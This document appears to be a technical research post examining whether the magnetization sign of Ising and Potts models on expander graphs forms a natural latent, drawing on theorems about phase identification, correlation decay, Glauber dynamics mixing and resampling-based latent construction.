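Nodes in real networks rarely all have the same number of neighbours. Basak and Dembo (2012), in *Ferromagnetic Ising measures on large locally tree-like graphs*, extended both statements to graphs whose neighbourhoods resemble random trees, such as random graphs with a prescribed mix of degrees. Again, expansion is needed only for the single law given the sign, not for the even mixture of plus and minus laws.

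The expansion condition is slightly weaker than the usual one. For each fixed positive share, it applies only to sets containing at least that share of the nodes, so a few small, poorly connected sets don't violate it. It holds for most random graphs with prescribed degrees when every node has at least three neighbours. Graphs with many isolated nodes fail the condition, which is appropriate because an isolated node carries no information about the others.

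The extension holds for all values of β except possibly a countable set. If every node has at least three neighbours, there are no exceptions above β ≈ 0.55. The calculations with ball averages rely on a regular tree, so Basak and Dembo instead identify the phase around a node by averaging the spins along a random walk that starts there. How reliably a region reveals the sign now depends on its surroundings, so the table's single error rate for each ball size has no direct counterpart here.

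### Why distant nodes are informative

A different line of research starts with one node and asks whether the spins far away from it carry any information about it. Gerschenfeld and Montanari (2007), in *Reconstruction for models on random graphs*, call the problem solvable if the spins at distance t or more remain informative about the node however large t is. For the Ising model on random d-regular graphs, they prove that it is solvable if and only if

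(d−1) tanh β > 1

On a regular tree without any fixed boundary, the corresponding condition is stricter:

(d−1) tanh² β > 1

With d = 3 and tanh β = 0.6, the left-hand side is 1.2 in the graph's condition and 0.72 in the tree's. Distant spins are therefore informative on the random graph but not on the tree, even though the two look identical near almost every node.

The tree's condition comes from comparing signal with noise. One can draw an Ising configuration on a tree by choosing the root's spin at random and letting each child copy its parent with probability (1 + θ)/2, here 80%, and take the opposite value otherwise. After t generations each spin has correlation θᵗ with the root. The number of spins is proportional to (d−1)ᵗ, so the root shifts their total by an amount proportional to (d−1)ᵗθᵗ, while random variation in the total is at least of order (d−1)^(t/2). The signal-to-noise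 ratio therefore changes by a factor of at most √((d−1)θ²) per generation. This factor is 0.85 in the example, so the signal is lost as t grows, and no other function of the spins recovers it.

This reasoning treats the branches of the tree as separate beyond the root. On the random graph, the branches meet again far from the root, and the rest of the graph keeps them in the same phase. The spins at two randomly chosen nodes therefore have a correlation close to m², or 0.8, at any distance. On the tree, the correlation between two spins 16 edges apart is 0.6¹⁶, or about 0.0003.

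Gerschenfeld and Montanari prove by contradiction that distant spins carry information through the magnetization. If distant spins were uninformative, two random nodes would be nearly uncorrelated, and the magnetization of a large graph would be close to zero. But when (d−1)θ > 1, nearly balanced configurations are exponentially rare, which contradicts the assumption. In the example, where each agreeing edge has weight 1 + θ and each disagreeing edge has weight 1 − θ, configurations very close to an even split have a total weight of at most roughly e^(0.693n), compared with about e^(0.732n) for all configurations. Below the threshold, even fixing all spins at distance t to +1 has a vanishing effect on the central spin as t grows.

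The same shortage of balanced configurations makes Glauber dynamics take exponentially long to mix at every β above the threshold, whereas the earlier counting argument covered only strong couplings.

On its own, this theorem is weaker evidence for strong redundancy than it may seem. It lets an observer use almost the whole graph to infer one spin, whereas strong redundancy requires inferring a global variable from one small region. The neighbourhood theorem establishes the latter. In the example, a ball of 22 nodes identifies the sign almost perfectly at a coupling where the tree's own condition fails.

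### Latents with more than two values

A phase can have more than two possible values. In the Potts model, each node takes one of q colours, and each edge whose ends agree multiplies the probability of a configuration by e^β. Basak, Dembo and Sly (2023), in *Potts and random cluster measures on locally regular-tree-like graphs*, prove the corresponding result for expanders that resemble a regular tree. Above a threshold in β, one colour dominates the graph, and given that colour, neighbourhoods follow the Potts distribution on the tree with that colour fixed on the distant boundary. Each of the q colours is equally likely to dominate, so the dominant colour is a redund with log₂ q bits of entropy.

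Their equations can be solved by hand for three colours and three neighbours per node. At e^β = 5, a node has the dominant colour 95.2% of the time and each of the other two 2.4% of the time. Observing that one node reduces the uncertainty about the dominant colour from 1.58 bits to 0.33 bits. Observing a larger ball reduces it further, since the proportions of colours in a ball vary less as it grows.

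On a 3-regular expander, the Ising magnetization rises continuously from zero as θ passes ½, so the phase is hard to identify just above the threshold. With three Potts colours, by contrast, the leading colour's share jumps from one third to two thirds at the threshold, e^β ≈ 3.85, so quite small regions are enough to identify the dominant colour as soon as there is one.

In *Characterizing the limiting critical Potts measures on locally regular-tree-like expander graphs*, Du and Zhou (2025) study the Potts model exactly at such a jump, with three or more colours and an external field that favours one of them. The graph can be in an ordered phase, where the favoured colour is strongly dominant, or a disordered phase, where its advantage is smaller. Du and Zhou prove that on expanders almost all neighbourhoods follow the same mixture of the two corresponding laws, and that in a typical configuration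 the whole graph is in one phase or the other. The latent is the phase, which has two values like the Ising sign, but no symmetry makes them equally likely.

Expansion also does not determine how likely each phase is. For any probability α from 0 to 1, Du and Zhou construct a sequence of expanders on which the disordered phase has limiting probability α, by adding and deleting carefully chosen edges in random regular graphs. Two such expanders can have the same number of neighbours per node, the same couplings and tree-like surroundings at almost every node. Yet the phase can have a full bit of entropy on one and be practically constant on the other, where α = 0, which makes it only a trivial redund there.

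For the ordinary Ising model, the earlier argument showed only that the magnetization of an expander is close to m or −m with probability tending to 1. Du and Zhou's proof also shows that the probability of any other value falls exponentially with the number of nodes.

### The ring and the square grid

On a ring, every node has two neighbours, so (d−1)θ is just θ, which is below 1 at every finite β. A large enough ring therefore lacks a phase at every positive temperature, not only at the β = 2 considered earlier. A formula that Dembo and Montanari derive for general graphs makes this explicit. It expresses the correlation between two nodes through the sets of edges that can connect them, and on a ring of n nodes there are only two such sets, one for each way round. For nodes at distance r, the correlation is

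(θʳ + θⁿ⁻ʳ) / (1 + θⁿ)

At θ = 0.6, the correlation between two nodes at distance 10 is only 0.006. The magnetization of a million-node ring then typically has a magnitude of around 0.002, and a short stretch of nodes gives almost no information about its sign.

The square grid is not an expander either, yet its phase can be read from small regions, so expansion is not necessary for redundancy. The standard proof counts the closed boundaries that separate +1 areas from −1 areas. A boundary that crosses ℓ edges has probability at most e^(−2βℓ), and there are at most about n·3^(ℓ+1) boundaries of that length. At large β, the long boundaries are too improbable to matter, and the short ones enclose few nodes. With the constants that Dembo and Montanari give, the average absolute magnetization at β = 2 is at least 0.83 on a square grid of any size, so a randomly chosen node matches the global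 majority at least 91% of the time.

A tree-like expander with four neighbours per node has its threshold at tanh β = 1/3, or β ≈ 0.35. The grid also has four neighbours per node, but its threshold is higher, at β ≈ 0.44. In both graphs, a path can continue in three ways at each node. On the grid, many of these paths meet again, so they carry less influence in total than the separate branches of a tree.

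The difference between the graphs matters most when β is between their two thresholds. At β = 0.4, a node on a large random 4-regular graph matches the global majority 87% of the time, while a node on a large grid does hardly better than chance. At β = 0.5, a node matches the majority about 96% of the time on either graph, because the magnetization is 0.91 on the grid, by C. N. Yang's exact 1952 formula, and 0.93 on the random graph, by the tree equations.

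## Theorems on whether the global phase accounts for what regions share

Small regions of an expander reveal the global phase. The size of the regions and the distance between them determine whether the phase also mediates, meaning that the regions share almost nothing else.

### Two halves of a network

At equilibrium, two parts of a network share information only through their borders. Wolf, Verstraete and colleagues (2007), in *Area laws in quantum systems*, prove this for classical models with short-range interactions. Let A and B be two sets of nodes with no node in common, and let ∂A be the nodes of A that have an edge leading out of A. The other nodes of A have no direct contact with the outside, so given the spins on ∂A they are independent of everything outside A. B can therefore give no information about A beyond what it gives about ∂A, and the same holds with A and B exchanged.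 For spins with two values,

I(A;B) = I(∂A;∂B) ≤ H(∂A) ≤ |∂A| bits

Wolf and colleagues state the bound for lattices, but the argument works on any graph.

A straight cut down the middle of a 1,000 × 1,000 grid leaves 1,000 border nodes in each half, so the halves share at most 1,000 bits. This limit grows only as √n. On an expander, at least cn/2 edges cross any even split. With a million nodes, three neighbours per node and c = 0.15, at least 75,000 edges cross the split and each half has at least 25,000 border nodes. The limit on shared information therefore grows in proportion to n.

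A one-bit variable can account for very little of this, because

I(A;B|Λ) ≥ I(A;B) − H(Λ)

If the halves share thousands of bits, the sign of the magnetization explains at most one of them.

The border bound is only an upper limit, so the halves might share much less. Single edges give a rough lower estimate. At θ = 0.6, two neighbours under the plus law are both +1 with probability 91.4%, both −1 with probability 1.9%, and different otherwise, which gives them 0.040 bits of mutual information. Crossing edges that lie close together may repeat the same information, so the estimate uses only edges at least five hops apart. Each chosen edge rules out at most 125 edges, including itself, so at least 600 of the 75,000 crossing edges can be chosen. If these are nearly independent, the halves share at least 24 bits beyond the sign. Treating all 75,000 as independent gives 3,000 bits. Neither figure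 is a proven bound, but both double when the network doubles in size.

The sign doesn't mediate perfectly between adjacent halves of a grid either, but leaving out a strip of ten columns, which is 1% of the nodes, removes nearly all of the remaining dependence. On the expander, each successive layer next to the cut contains at least 5% of what is left of the second half. Leaving out ten layers therefore removes at least 40% of that half, and the remainder still has a border proportional in size to n.

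### When distances are only log n

Small regions have small borders, so they do better if the correlations between them fade quickly enough. Under the plus law on the infinite tree, each hop multiplies the correlation between two spins by

λ = θ(1 − h²) / (1 − θ²h²)

where h is the average spin at the outer end of a removed edge, as before. For three neighbours per node this simplifies to λ = (1 − θ)/(2θ), which is 1/3 at θ = 0.6.

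Two random nodes of a 1,000 × 1,000 grid are 667 hops apart on average. A factor of 1/3 per hop would reduce their correlation to about 10⁻³¹⁸. In a random 3-regular graph of the same size, most pairs are only about 20 hops apart, and the same factor leaves a correlation of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In general, at a distance of log n / log(d−1),

λʳ = n^(−log(1/λ)/log(d−1))

Exponential decay in distance thus becomes only a power of n, here n^(−1.58).

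The size of λʳ matters because so many nodes lie at large distances. The tree has 3·2^(r−1) nodes at distance r from a given node, each with correlation λʳ, so the total correlation with a layer changes by a factor of (d−1)λ per hop. At θ = 0.6 this factor is 2/3, and the correlations sum to 3 over all layers. The variance of the magnetization within a phase is then about four times what it would be for independent spins with the same average.

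If (d−1)λ were above 1, distant layers would matter more than near ones, and small correlations would add up to large collective fluctuations that the sign doesn't describe. With three neighbours, (d−1)λ equals (1 − θ)/θ, which is below 1 exactly when θ > ½. So wherever there is a phase to identify, correlations within it shrink with distance faster than the number of nodes grows. The margin is small near the threshold, and at θ = 0.52 the correlation between typical nodes falls only as n^(−1.12).

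The tree calculation describes neighbourhoods of fixed size. Nodes log n hops apart need a separate proof, because a ball that large contains cycles. In *Low-Temperature Ising Dynamics with Random Initializations*, Gheissari and Sinclair (2021) give such a proof for random regular graphs at strong coupling. They compare the probability that a node v is +1 in two cases. In the first, the whole graph is in the plus phase. In the second, every spin just outside a ball of radius r around v is fixed at +1. The two probabilities differ by at most Ce^(−βr/C), for every node and for r up to half the typical distance in the graph.

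The proof draws a configuration for each situation and reveals both from the edge of the ball inwards. If both are +1 on a closed surface, the proof can use identical spins inside that surface. Otherwise, a path of nodes that are −1 in at least one configuration runs from the edge to v. On an expander, every cluster of −1 spins has many disagreeing edges, so such a path is exponentially unlikely at large β.

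This comparison also limits how much we can learn about v from a distant region. The spin at v is most likely to be +1 when all the distant spins are +1, so no distant region can raise that probability by more than the bound. The probability averages to its overall value across arrangements of the distant spins, so the average reduction is also within the bound.

Gheissari and Sinclair need the decay to be faster than the exponential growth of the balls. They prove this only for sufficiently large β, but expect it to hold down to the threshold. On grids of two or more dimensions with wrapped edges, where balls grow slowly, they prove the corresponding decay at every β above the threshold.

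### Choosing small, scattered regions

An observer can avoid the problem with large halves by choosing small regions and spreading them out. The earlier count of radius-2 balls in a million-node 3-regular graph extends to other graph sizes and gaps. An n-node 3-regular graph has room for at least n/(3·2^(g+3) − 2) such balls with at least g hops between any two.

If a single path joins two balls, their mutual information equals that of the two spins at the path's ends, by the border argument. For small correlations, this is about λ^(2g)/(2 ln 2) bits. The table shows the results at θ = 0.6. Its last column assumes every pair is at the minimum gap, although most pairs are further apart.

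| Gap | Balls that fit, at least | Shared by one pair, given the sign | Sum over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hops | 1,305 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ bits | 10 bits |
| 7 hops | 325 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ bits | 0.008 bits |
| 9 hops | 81 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ bits | 0.000006 bits |

The 325 balls in the middle row have a total correlation of about 320 bits before conditioning on the sign, because each ball repeats the same bit. The sign accounts for nearly all of this correlation. These figures are estimates because they leave out longer routes through the graph and dependences among three or more balls.

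For a fixed number of balls, doubling the network's size allows one more hop between them and divides the pairwise error by nine, so the error falls roughly as n^(−3.17). By the same crude sum, the total error still vanishes if the number of balls grows with the network, provided it grows more slowly than about n^0.6.

An observer can merge the 325 balls into two parts of about 162 balls each, and the parts need not be connected. The two resulting observables almost never disagree about the sign and share only about 0.004 bits beyond it. This follows Wentworth and Lorell's advice to group observables into chunks, but the chunks are scattered samples instead of connected blocks. An agent whose sensors each take in a large share of the network can't group its observables this way.

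For randomly placed balls, mediation follows without these estimates from a theorem of Montanari and colleagues, which shows that averages of local quantities over a tree-like regular expander are nearly constant given the sign. The variance of such an average equals the average covariance over all pairs of nodes, so that covariance is close to zero. The theorem also allows a different local quantity at each node, so positive and negative covariances can't simply cancel. Two balls of fixed size placed at random therefore become independent given the sign as the graph grows. Such balls also reveal the sign if they are large enough, so the sign is an approximate natural latent over them whenever (d−1)θ > 1. The theorem gives no estimate of how large the graph must be.

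### Deviations as small independent clusters

At strong coupling, mediation can be proved without assuming that the graph looks like a tree. Jenssen, Keevash and Perkins (2018), in *Algorithms for #BIS-hard problems on expander graphs*, consider the Potts model with q colours on any expander with at most d neighbours per node. They assume

β ≥ (4 + 2 ln(qd)) / c

where β is the reward for each edge whose ends have the same colour. Configurations in which no colour covers more than half the nodes then have a total probability of at most e^(−n).

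Suppose red is the dominant colour. The remaining nodes form connected clusters, which Jenssen and colleagues call polymers. A cluster of t nodes has at least ct outgoing edges, and each of them costs a factor of e^(−β). With at most (q−1)ᵗ ways to colour it, its total weight is at most

((q−1)e^(−βc))ᵗ

Any given node belongs to at most (ed)ᵗ connected clusters of t nodes, where e is the base of natural logarithms. At the assumed β, the weight of a cluster falls faster than the number of possible clusters rises as t grows. The clusters occur independently, except that two clusters can't touch.

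The cluster expansion accounts for that rule by writing the logarithm of the model's normalizing constant as a sum over groups of clusters that touch or overlap in a chain. Two regions can influence each other only through groups that reach from one to the other, and a wide gap requires a large group. The groups that pass through a given node and have total size r or more contribute at most e^(−r). Raising β by 1/c shrinks this bound by another factor of e per unit of size. Given the dominant colour, distant regions therefore deviate from it almost independently.

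The same calculation gives an efficient algorithm for the normalizing constant. Because large groups contribute little, summing only those of size up to about log(n/ε) approximates the constant to within a factor of e^ε, in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. Jenssen and colleagues also sample configurations by picking a dominant colour at random, scattering small clusters over the graph and colouring each cluster. This matches the structure of a natural latent, with one global choice followed by nearly independent local details.

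Expansion helps computation when there are three or more colours. On general graphs, approximating the normalizing constant is then at least as hard as approximately counting the independent sets of a bipartite graph, for which no efficient method is known. For the Ising model, efficient algorithms already existed on all graphs at all temperatures. All of these algorithms start from the model and its possible dominant colours, so they don't solve the problem of an observer who sees only data and doesn't know which variable to look for.

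The general guarantee also requires very strong coupling. With two colours, five neighbours per node and c = 0.5, it applies only from β ≈ 17.2 upwards. At that strength, a node whose five neighbours share a colour differs from them with probability around e^(−86), so in a network of any realistic size, all nodes typically have the same colour. For random regular graphs, Jenssen and colleagues lower the required β to a constant times log(qd)/d.

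Helmuth, Jenssen and Perkins (2020), in *Finite-size scaling, phase coexistence, and algorithms for the random cluster model*, extend the method to every temperature when d ≥ 5 and the number of colours is large. The random cluster model selects a set of edges, then gives each connected component one random colour, which produces a Potts configuration. On tree-like graphs where small sets expand strongly, the correlation between the selection of any two edges falls exponentially with the distance between them, except at the critical β. Most other methods show only that randomly chosen pairs become uncorrelated, so some exceptional pairs could remain correlated.

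At the critical β, a random regular graph can be in a disordered phase or in a phase dominated by one of the q colours. Helmuth and colleagues find that the odds of order approach q to 1 when q is large. The q + 1 phases are then about equally likely, so the phase has about log₂(q+1) bits of entropy.

### Is there another global variable besides the magnetization?

Even if local correlations are weak given the sign, some other pattern could still link many distant spins. *Fixed-Magnetization Ising on Random Graphs up to Reconstruction* (Gheissari, Perkins and Yap, 2025) addresses this possibility on random regular graphs by restricting the Ising model to configurations with one exact magnetization η. Its results hold below the reconstruction threshold, where (d−1) tanh² β < 1 and distant spins on the d-regular tree carry no information about the root. With three neighbours per node, this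 range includes all θ below 0.707, and phases exist in the part above 0.5.

For every η strictly between −1 and 1, they prove that the neighbourhoods of almost all nodes follow a single tree law with average spin η. A central step is to show that two configurations drawn independently with the same η on the same graph are uncorrelated except for their common average. If a further global variable influenced many spins, some pairs of draws would resemble each other more than other pairs. They first rule this out in a modified model, which picks the configuration before drawing a graph to suit it, and then transfer the result to ordinary random graphs.

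At the typical magnetization, this agrees with the earlier result that random balls become independent given the sign. It adds information about magnetizations that almost never occur at equilibrium, including an exactly even split. If the magnetization can move at all from an even split, it tends to drift towards one of the phases. If something holds it at zero, each neighbourhood follows the tree law with no preferred direction, and there is no overall majority for a small region to reveal.

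Gheissari and colleagues expect their formula for evenly split configurations to fail above the reconstruction threshold, where these configurations may form many separate groups. This would hardly affect the sign as a latent at equilibrium, because evenly split configurations are exponentially rare, but it could matter while a network is still settling from a random start. They show that for weaker couplings, β < 1/(8√(d−1)), the choice of majority is the only obstacle that takes Glauber dynamics exponentially long to overcome. That range includes couplings strong enough for phases only when nodes have many neighbours, and d ≥ 66 is enough.

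### A redund that does not mediate

Any mediator determines any redund, so another agent's mediator still determines the sign, up to a small error, even where the sign itself fails to mediate. Suppose M is an exact mediator between two balls of radius 2 at θ = 0.6. Each ball leaves 0.014 bits of uncertainty about the sign, so M leaves at most 0.028 bits. A word for the majority therefore still has meaning for anyone with a complete model of what the balls share.

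The sign is no longer a complete summary of what the regions share. Wentworth and Lorell need mediation to prove that a latent contains every other redund, and a Potts model with three colours shows what can go wrong without it. Let Λ record only whether red dominates. Any large enough region reveals Λ, which has 0.92 bits of entropy. If red doesn't dominate, the regions still agree on which of the other two colours does, so on average they share another 0.67 bits. A second agent might record only whether blue dominates, and neither agent could work out the other's variable from their own. Recording the dominant colour itself solves the problem in this case, because it is also a redund and determines both variables.

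The two halves of an expander offer no such easy solution. By the border argument, the border spins of either half form an exact mediator. If one agent uses the first half's border spins and another uses the second half's, both can compute the majority sign, but they can't translate the rest of their variables into each other's. At θ = 0.6, each border spin has 0.30 bits of entropy given the sign, and knowing a neighbour across the cut removes only 0.04 of those bits. Adding the border spins to the sign therefore restores mediation but loses redundancy.

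## Theorems on what survives repeated resampling

If many regions of a network carry the same information, that information survives the loss of any one of them. Wentworth (2022), in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, uses this fact to look for shared variables without naming them in advance. The method picks one variable at random, replaces its value with a new draw from its distribution given all the others, and repeats this many times. The redundant information is the information about the initial state that remains in the final state.

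One of Wentworth's examples is a spinning gear divided into patches of about a hundred atoms. Resampling a patch replaces its atoms' random vibrations with new ones, but their average motion still has to match the rotation of the other patches, so the gear's rotation speed survives.

In an Ising model, redrawing one spin at a time given the rest is exactly Glauber dynamics. We can therefore use theorems about Glauber dynamics to determine what this method can find on an expander.

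### Finite systems and the infinite limit

The simplest case is a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, redrawing either one given the other returns the same value, so the original result survives forever. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and the correlation with the original result after k redraws is 0.8ᵏ, or about 0.01 after 20. In a finite system, information survives indefinitely only if an exact constraint preserves it, such as a function of some variables that always equals a function of others.

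Repeatedly resampling correlated Gaussian variables gradually erases the information about their starting values, but the values do not collapse onto their mean. A reader of the proposal objected that both would happen, then soon corrected the second point. For two standard normal variables with correlation 0.9, each redraw sets one variable to 0.9 times the other, plus fresh noise with variance 0.19. After k redraws, the expected value is 0.9ᵏ times the starting value, so it drifts toward the mean, but the noise keeps the variance at 1. The first redraw leaves 1.2 bits of information about the start, and the twentieth leaves 0.01.

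A finite Ising model has the same problem. Every configuration has positive probability at any finite β, so there are no exact constraints, and no information about the initial configuration survives indefinite resampling.

Wentworth answers that large systems can lose information very slowly. His example is a stick of unknown length, measured n times with standard error σ each time. Each round redraws the length given the measurements, then the measurements given the length. Each step shifts the average measurement by about σ/√n, so after T rounds the average has drifted by about σ√(2T/n). With a million measurements and σ = 1 cm, the drift is about 0.014 cm after 100 rounds and 1.4 cm after a million. The length survives if n goes to infinity before T, but nothing survives if the order is reversed.

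Wentworth sketches proofs of two theorems for the infinite case, aiming for "physics-level rigor" and expecting subtle errors in how he handles limits. The first theorem is that variables that interact only with their neighbours still do so once we know what survives resampling. The second concerns an infinite sequence of nested layers, each of which separates everything inside it from everything outside. Given what survives, the first layer's information about the nth tends to zero as n grows. This is because information can travel far only if every layer on the way determines it, and anything that two separate layers both determine survives when either one is resampled.

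This second theorem relies on the layers around a node, and an expander has few of them. A random 3-regular graph with a million nodes has only a couple of dozen layers around any node.

Another reader criticized the limit, arguing that no information survives if the number of variables is finite, while the surviving information may be infinite if the number is infinite from the start. The second theorem also assumes a summary of what survives and does not show that a small one exists.

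In a network of n nodes, let one unit of time be n redraws, so that each node is redrawn once per unit on average. After t units, about ne^(−t) nodes have never been redrawn and still have their original spins. In a million-node network, that is about 45 nodes after 10 units and almost certainly none after 20. At any fixed t, this number grows in proportion to n, so removing all the local detail takes a time of at least order log n. The method finds a small global variable only if that variable lasts much longer than that.

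### Redrawing every variable once

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) avoid long runs in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. They redraw each part once, given the original values of all the others, and use the full set of new values, X′, as the latent. Suppose the parts are three blocks of 500 rolls of a biased die. To redraw the first block, one infers a bias from the other 1,000 rolls and simulates 500 new rolls with it, so the new rolls resemble the old ones only in their bias.

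This construction uses a looser redundancy condition than H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε. Each part has to give nearly as much information about Λ as all the parts do together:

I(Λ;X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε

Λ may therefore contain randomness of its own, as X′ does.

The first theorem about X′ is that its redundancy error limits its mediation error. For two parts the proof is short. By construction, X′₁ has the same joint distribution with X₂ as X₁ does, so

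H(X₂|X′) ≤ H(X₂|X′₁) = H(X₂|X₁)

Subtracting H(X₂|X₁,X′) from both ends gives

I(X₁;X₂|X′) ≤ I(X₂;X′|X₁)

The left side is the mediation error and the right side is a redundancy error, so redundancy implies naturality for X′. The argument about expanders makes this inference without justifying it, and it remains unjustified for other redunds, such as the sign of the magnetization.

The second theorem covers three or more parts. If any latent over them is natural with small errors, X′ also has small errors, at most 9 times one of the original errors plus 7 times the other. A large error in X′ therefore rules out any good natural latent.

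Wentworth and Lorell check this on a standard normal variable and 24 measurements of it, each with a standard error of 0.5. One measurement reduces the variable's variance from 1 to 0.2, and all 24 reduce it to 0.0103. A single measurement therefore gives ½ log₂(0.2/0.0103), or 2.14 bits, less information about the variable than all 24 do. X′, which they compute without reference to the hidden variable, has a redundancy error of 2.13 bits and a mediation error of 0.001 bits. By the theorem, no latent in this system can have both errors below 0.13 bits. They see X′ as mainly useful for ruling out better latents in this way. They expect people to find latents in practice by guessing a candidate and testing it.

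On the million-node 3-regular expander considered earlier, the result depends on the choice of parts. If the parts are 325 small scattered balls, any 324 of them determine the phase almost perfectly. X′ is then a fresh sample of all 325 balls from the same phase, and it shares little with the original sample except the sign.

If the parts are three large adjacent pieces, redrawing one also copies information into it from the other two across the border, and its old version gives only a small part of that information. If the crossing edges carry nearly independent information, as in the earlier estimate for two halves, the redundancy error of X′ grows in proportion to n. By the second theorem, no natural latent with small errors would then exist over these pieces, so the sign's failure to mediate between large pieces would not be due to a poor choice of variable.

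Redrawing a latent from its distribution given just one of two parts can increase its redundancy error by an arbitrarily large factor. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argued in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that the factor was at most nine, but their proof relied on an approximation that fails for very unlikely outcomes. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample with a factor above 10. A similar bound does hold if the errors are measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions it compares symmetrically.

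A later update in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes continuing work on the related question of whether any natural latent that contains randomness of its own can be replaced by an almost equally good one that does not. The sign of the magnetization is a function of the spins, so its status does not depend on the answer.

### When the whole state mixes rapidly

On a random d-regular graph, the mixing time of Glauber dynamics from its worst starting configuration changes abruptly at β = artanh(1/(d−1)), which is also the threshold above which phases exist. The mixing time is of order log n below the threshold (the high-temperature side), polynomial in n at the threshold, and exponential in n above it. *Rapid phase ordering for Ising and Potts dynamics on random regular graphs* (Gheissari, Sly and Sohn, 2025) collects these results.

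Below the threshold, the process soon erases all information about its starting state, so resampling finds no latent. Distant regions also share almost no information at a single moment. *Glauber Dynamics on Trees and Hyperbolic Graphs*, by Berger, Kenyon and colleagues, proves a general version of this second result for graphs with a bounded number of neighbours per node. The relaxation time is the time the slowest-fading statistic takes to shrink by a factor of e. If it stays bounded as the graph grows, the mutual information between a fixed set of nodes and all the spins at distance r falls exponentially with r. Roughly, influence takes time proportional to r to travel r hops, and by then the process has lost nearly all of it.

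For example, when d = 3 and θ = 0.4, θ is below the threshold of 0.5. If a single path with 10 edges joins two balls, the spins at its ends have a correlation of 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. The balls then share less than 10⁻⁸ bits of information. By the inequality for shared information, a variable that each ball determines to within 0.01 bits has at most about 0.02 bits of entropy.

So the most literal version of the argument for easier redundancy, in which the whole state mixes rapidly, fails for regions at a single moment as well as for redundancy over time.

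This conclusion depends on what "rapid" means. Computer scientists often call mixing rapid if it takes polynomial time, and mixing that slow can coexist with a global variable. Berger and colleagues show this for balls cut from hyperbolic tilings, which are infinite planar patterns that expand at every scale. The relaxation time on these balls is polynomial at every β, yet at large β the correlation between any two spins stays above a fixed positive number.

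The finite balls allow this because they are not expanders. Their spins can be changed one at a time from all +1 to all −1 without ever creating more than about log n disagreeing edges, so even the least likely configuration along the way is less likely than full agreement only by a power of n. No such path exists on an expander, because the spins must pass through an even split, and every even split has too many disagreeing edges.

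Slow mixing does not guarantee a redund. Gerschenfeld and Montanari point out that a process can mix slowly even when distant nodes give no information about each other.

### The window between log n and exponential time

Above the threshold, Glauber dynamics can still mix quickly within a phase. Gheissari and Sinclair studied the dynamics started from all +1 or all −1 with equal probability. On random regular graphs at large β, it comes close to the full equilibrium distribution after about n log n updates, or log n units of time. The random start chooses the phase, so the dynamics only has to produce the local detail.

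Gheissari, Sly and Sohn extended this to every starting configuration with a large enough majority. Their theorem requires d ≥ 7, β above a bound of order (log d)/d, and a starting magnetization above a bound of order 1/log d. On almost all large random d-regular graphs, there is then a constant C such that at every time t in the range

C log n ≤ t ≤ e^(n/C)

the distribution of the spins differs from equilibrium within the majority's phase by at most n^(−10). No event's probability is off by more than that amount. They expect the theorem to hold for d ≥ 3 as well, but their proof can't yet handle short cycles that happen to be all −1. They also prove a version for the Potts model, in which the colour that starts with a sufficient lead goes on to dominate.

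This gives the resampling method the time limits it lacked. Suppose X₀ comes from the equilibrium distribution, Λ is the sign of its magnetization, and Xₜ is the configuration at a time t within the window. X₀ determines Λ exactly, and Xₜ determines it except with probability of order n^(−10). Given Λ, the distribution of Xₜ is almost the same for nearly every X₀. Because a configuration has at most n bits of entropy, X₀ and Xₜ share only about n^(−9) bits beyond Λ.

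The sign is therefore a natural latent between the two moments, as Wentworth and Lorell expected for systems with separated timescales. Well before time log n, the two configurations also share local detail, and after an exponentially long time they no longer share even the sign.

An observer who can run the dynamics could use this window without knowing about magnetization. If m₀ = 0.9, two independent late configurations agree at about 90% of the nodes if they are in the same phase, and at about 10% if they are in opposite phases. Runs from many starts therefore fall into two obvious groups. The observer can't see this from a single run, because it stays in one phase.

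After a time of order log n, the configuration is nearly a sample from one phase, so the earlier theorems about reading the phase from balls at a single moment also apply to it. But the process has only spread a majority that was already present at the start.

Two papers from October 2026 extend the range of β closer to the threshold, which is near 1/d for large d. The 2025 proof relied on minority spins forming only small clusters, which fails when β is below about (log d)/d. *Improved rapid phase ordering for Ising dynamics on random regular graphs* (Li and Sly, 2026) proves the same kind of result at β = C/d for any sufficiently large constant C. The required starting majority shrinks to zero as C and d grow.

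Li and Sly also explain informally why settling takes only log n time. They compare two runs on the same graph, one from the biased start and one already in the plus phase. Both runs redraw the same node at the same time, using the same random number. Even if their spins at that node differed before, they now agree unless the random number falls between the two runs' probabilities of +1. In the plus phase, most nodes have mostly +1 neighbours, so both probabilities are close to 1 and nearly equal.

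They estimate that each disagreement between the runs disappears at a rate of about 1 per unit of time and creates new ones at a rate of about 4Ce^(−0.96C). For C = 5, the second rate is 0.16, so after 11 units of time, 10,000 disagreements would shrink to about one. The estimate fails at nodes where many neighbours disagree between the runs. The graph's expansion and tree-like structure limit this problem by preventing a sparse set of disagreements from crowding around many nodes at once.

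Paliy and Sohn (2026), in *Rapid mixing within a phase for Ising models*, use a different method and obtain an explicit starting condition. For large d and

c₀/d ≤ β ≤ 1/(16√d)

where c₀ is a constant, any starting magnetization of at least 2β is enough. The process then settles within about n log n single updates and stays in the phase for an exponentially long time. The range is empty unless d is at least 256c₀². Since phases exist only above roughly 1/d, c₀ must be greater than 1, so the result applies only to networks with hundreds of neighbours per node or more.

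### Starts near an even split

These theorems require a bias that stays fixed as n grows, so none of them covers a network whose spins start as fair coin flips. With a million nodes, the starting magnetization of such a network is typically around 0.001.

Gheissari, Sly and Sohn identify an obstacle known in combinatorics as a friendly bisection, a division of the graph into two halves in which nodes have at least as many neighbours in their own half as in the other. Suppose each node has seven neighbours, at least four of them in its own half, and one half is all +1 and the other all −1. Every node then agrees with most of its neighbours, so in the limit of infinite β no spin ever changes, although the network as a whole has no majority. Similar configurations with a slight majority can also trap the process.

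At finite β, a spin can take the value opposite to most of its neighbours. At β = 2, a node with four neighbours on its own side and three on the other takes the opposite value in about 1.8% of redraws. With a five-to-two split, this happens about six times in a million. A spin that changes often changes back at its next redraw, because most of its neighbours are still on its old side. The process escapes only if enough nodes change together to shift the odds in their neighbours' redraws. Whether this happens quickly is an open question that simulations from random starts can test.

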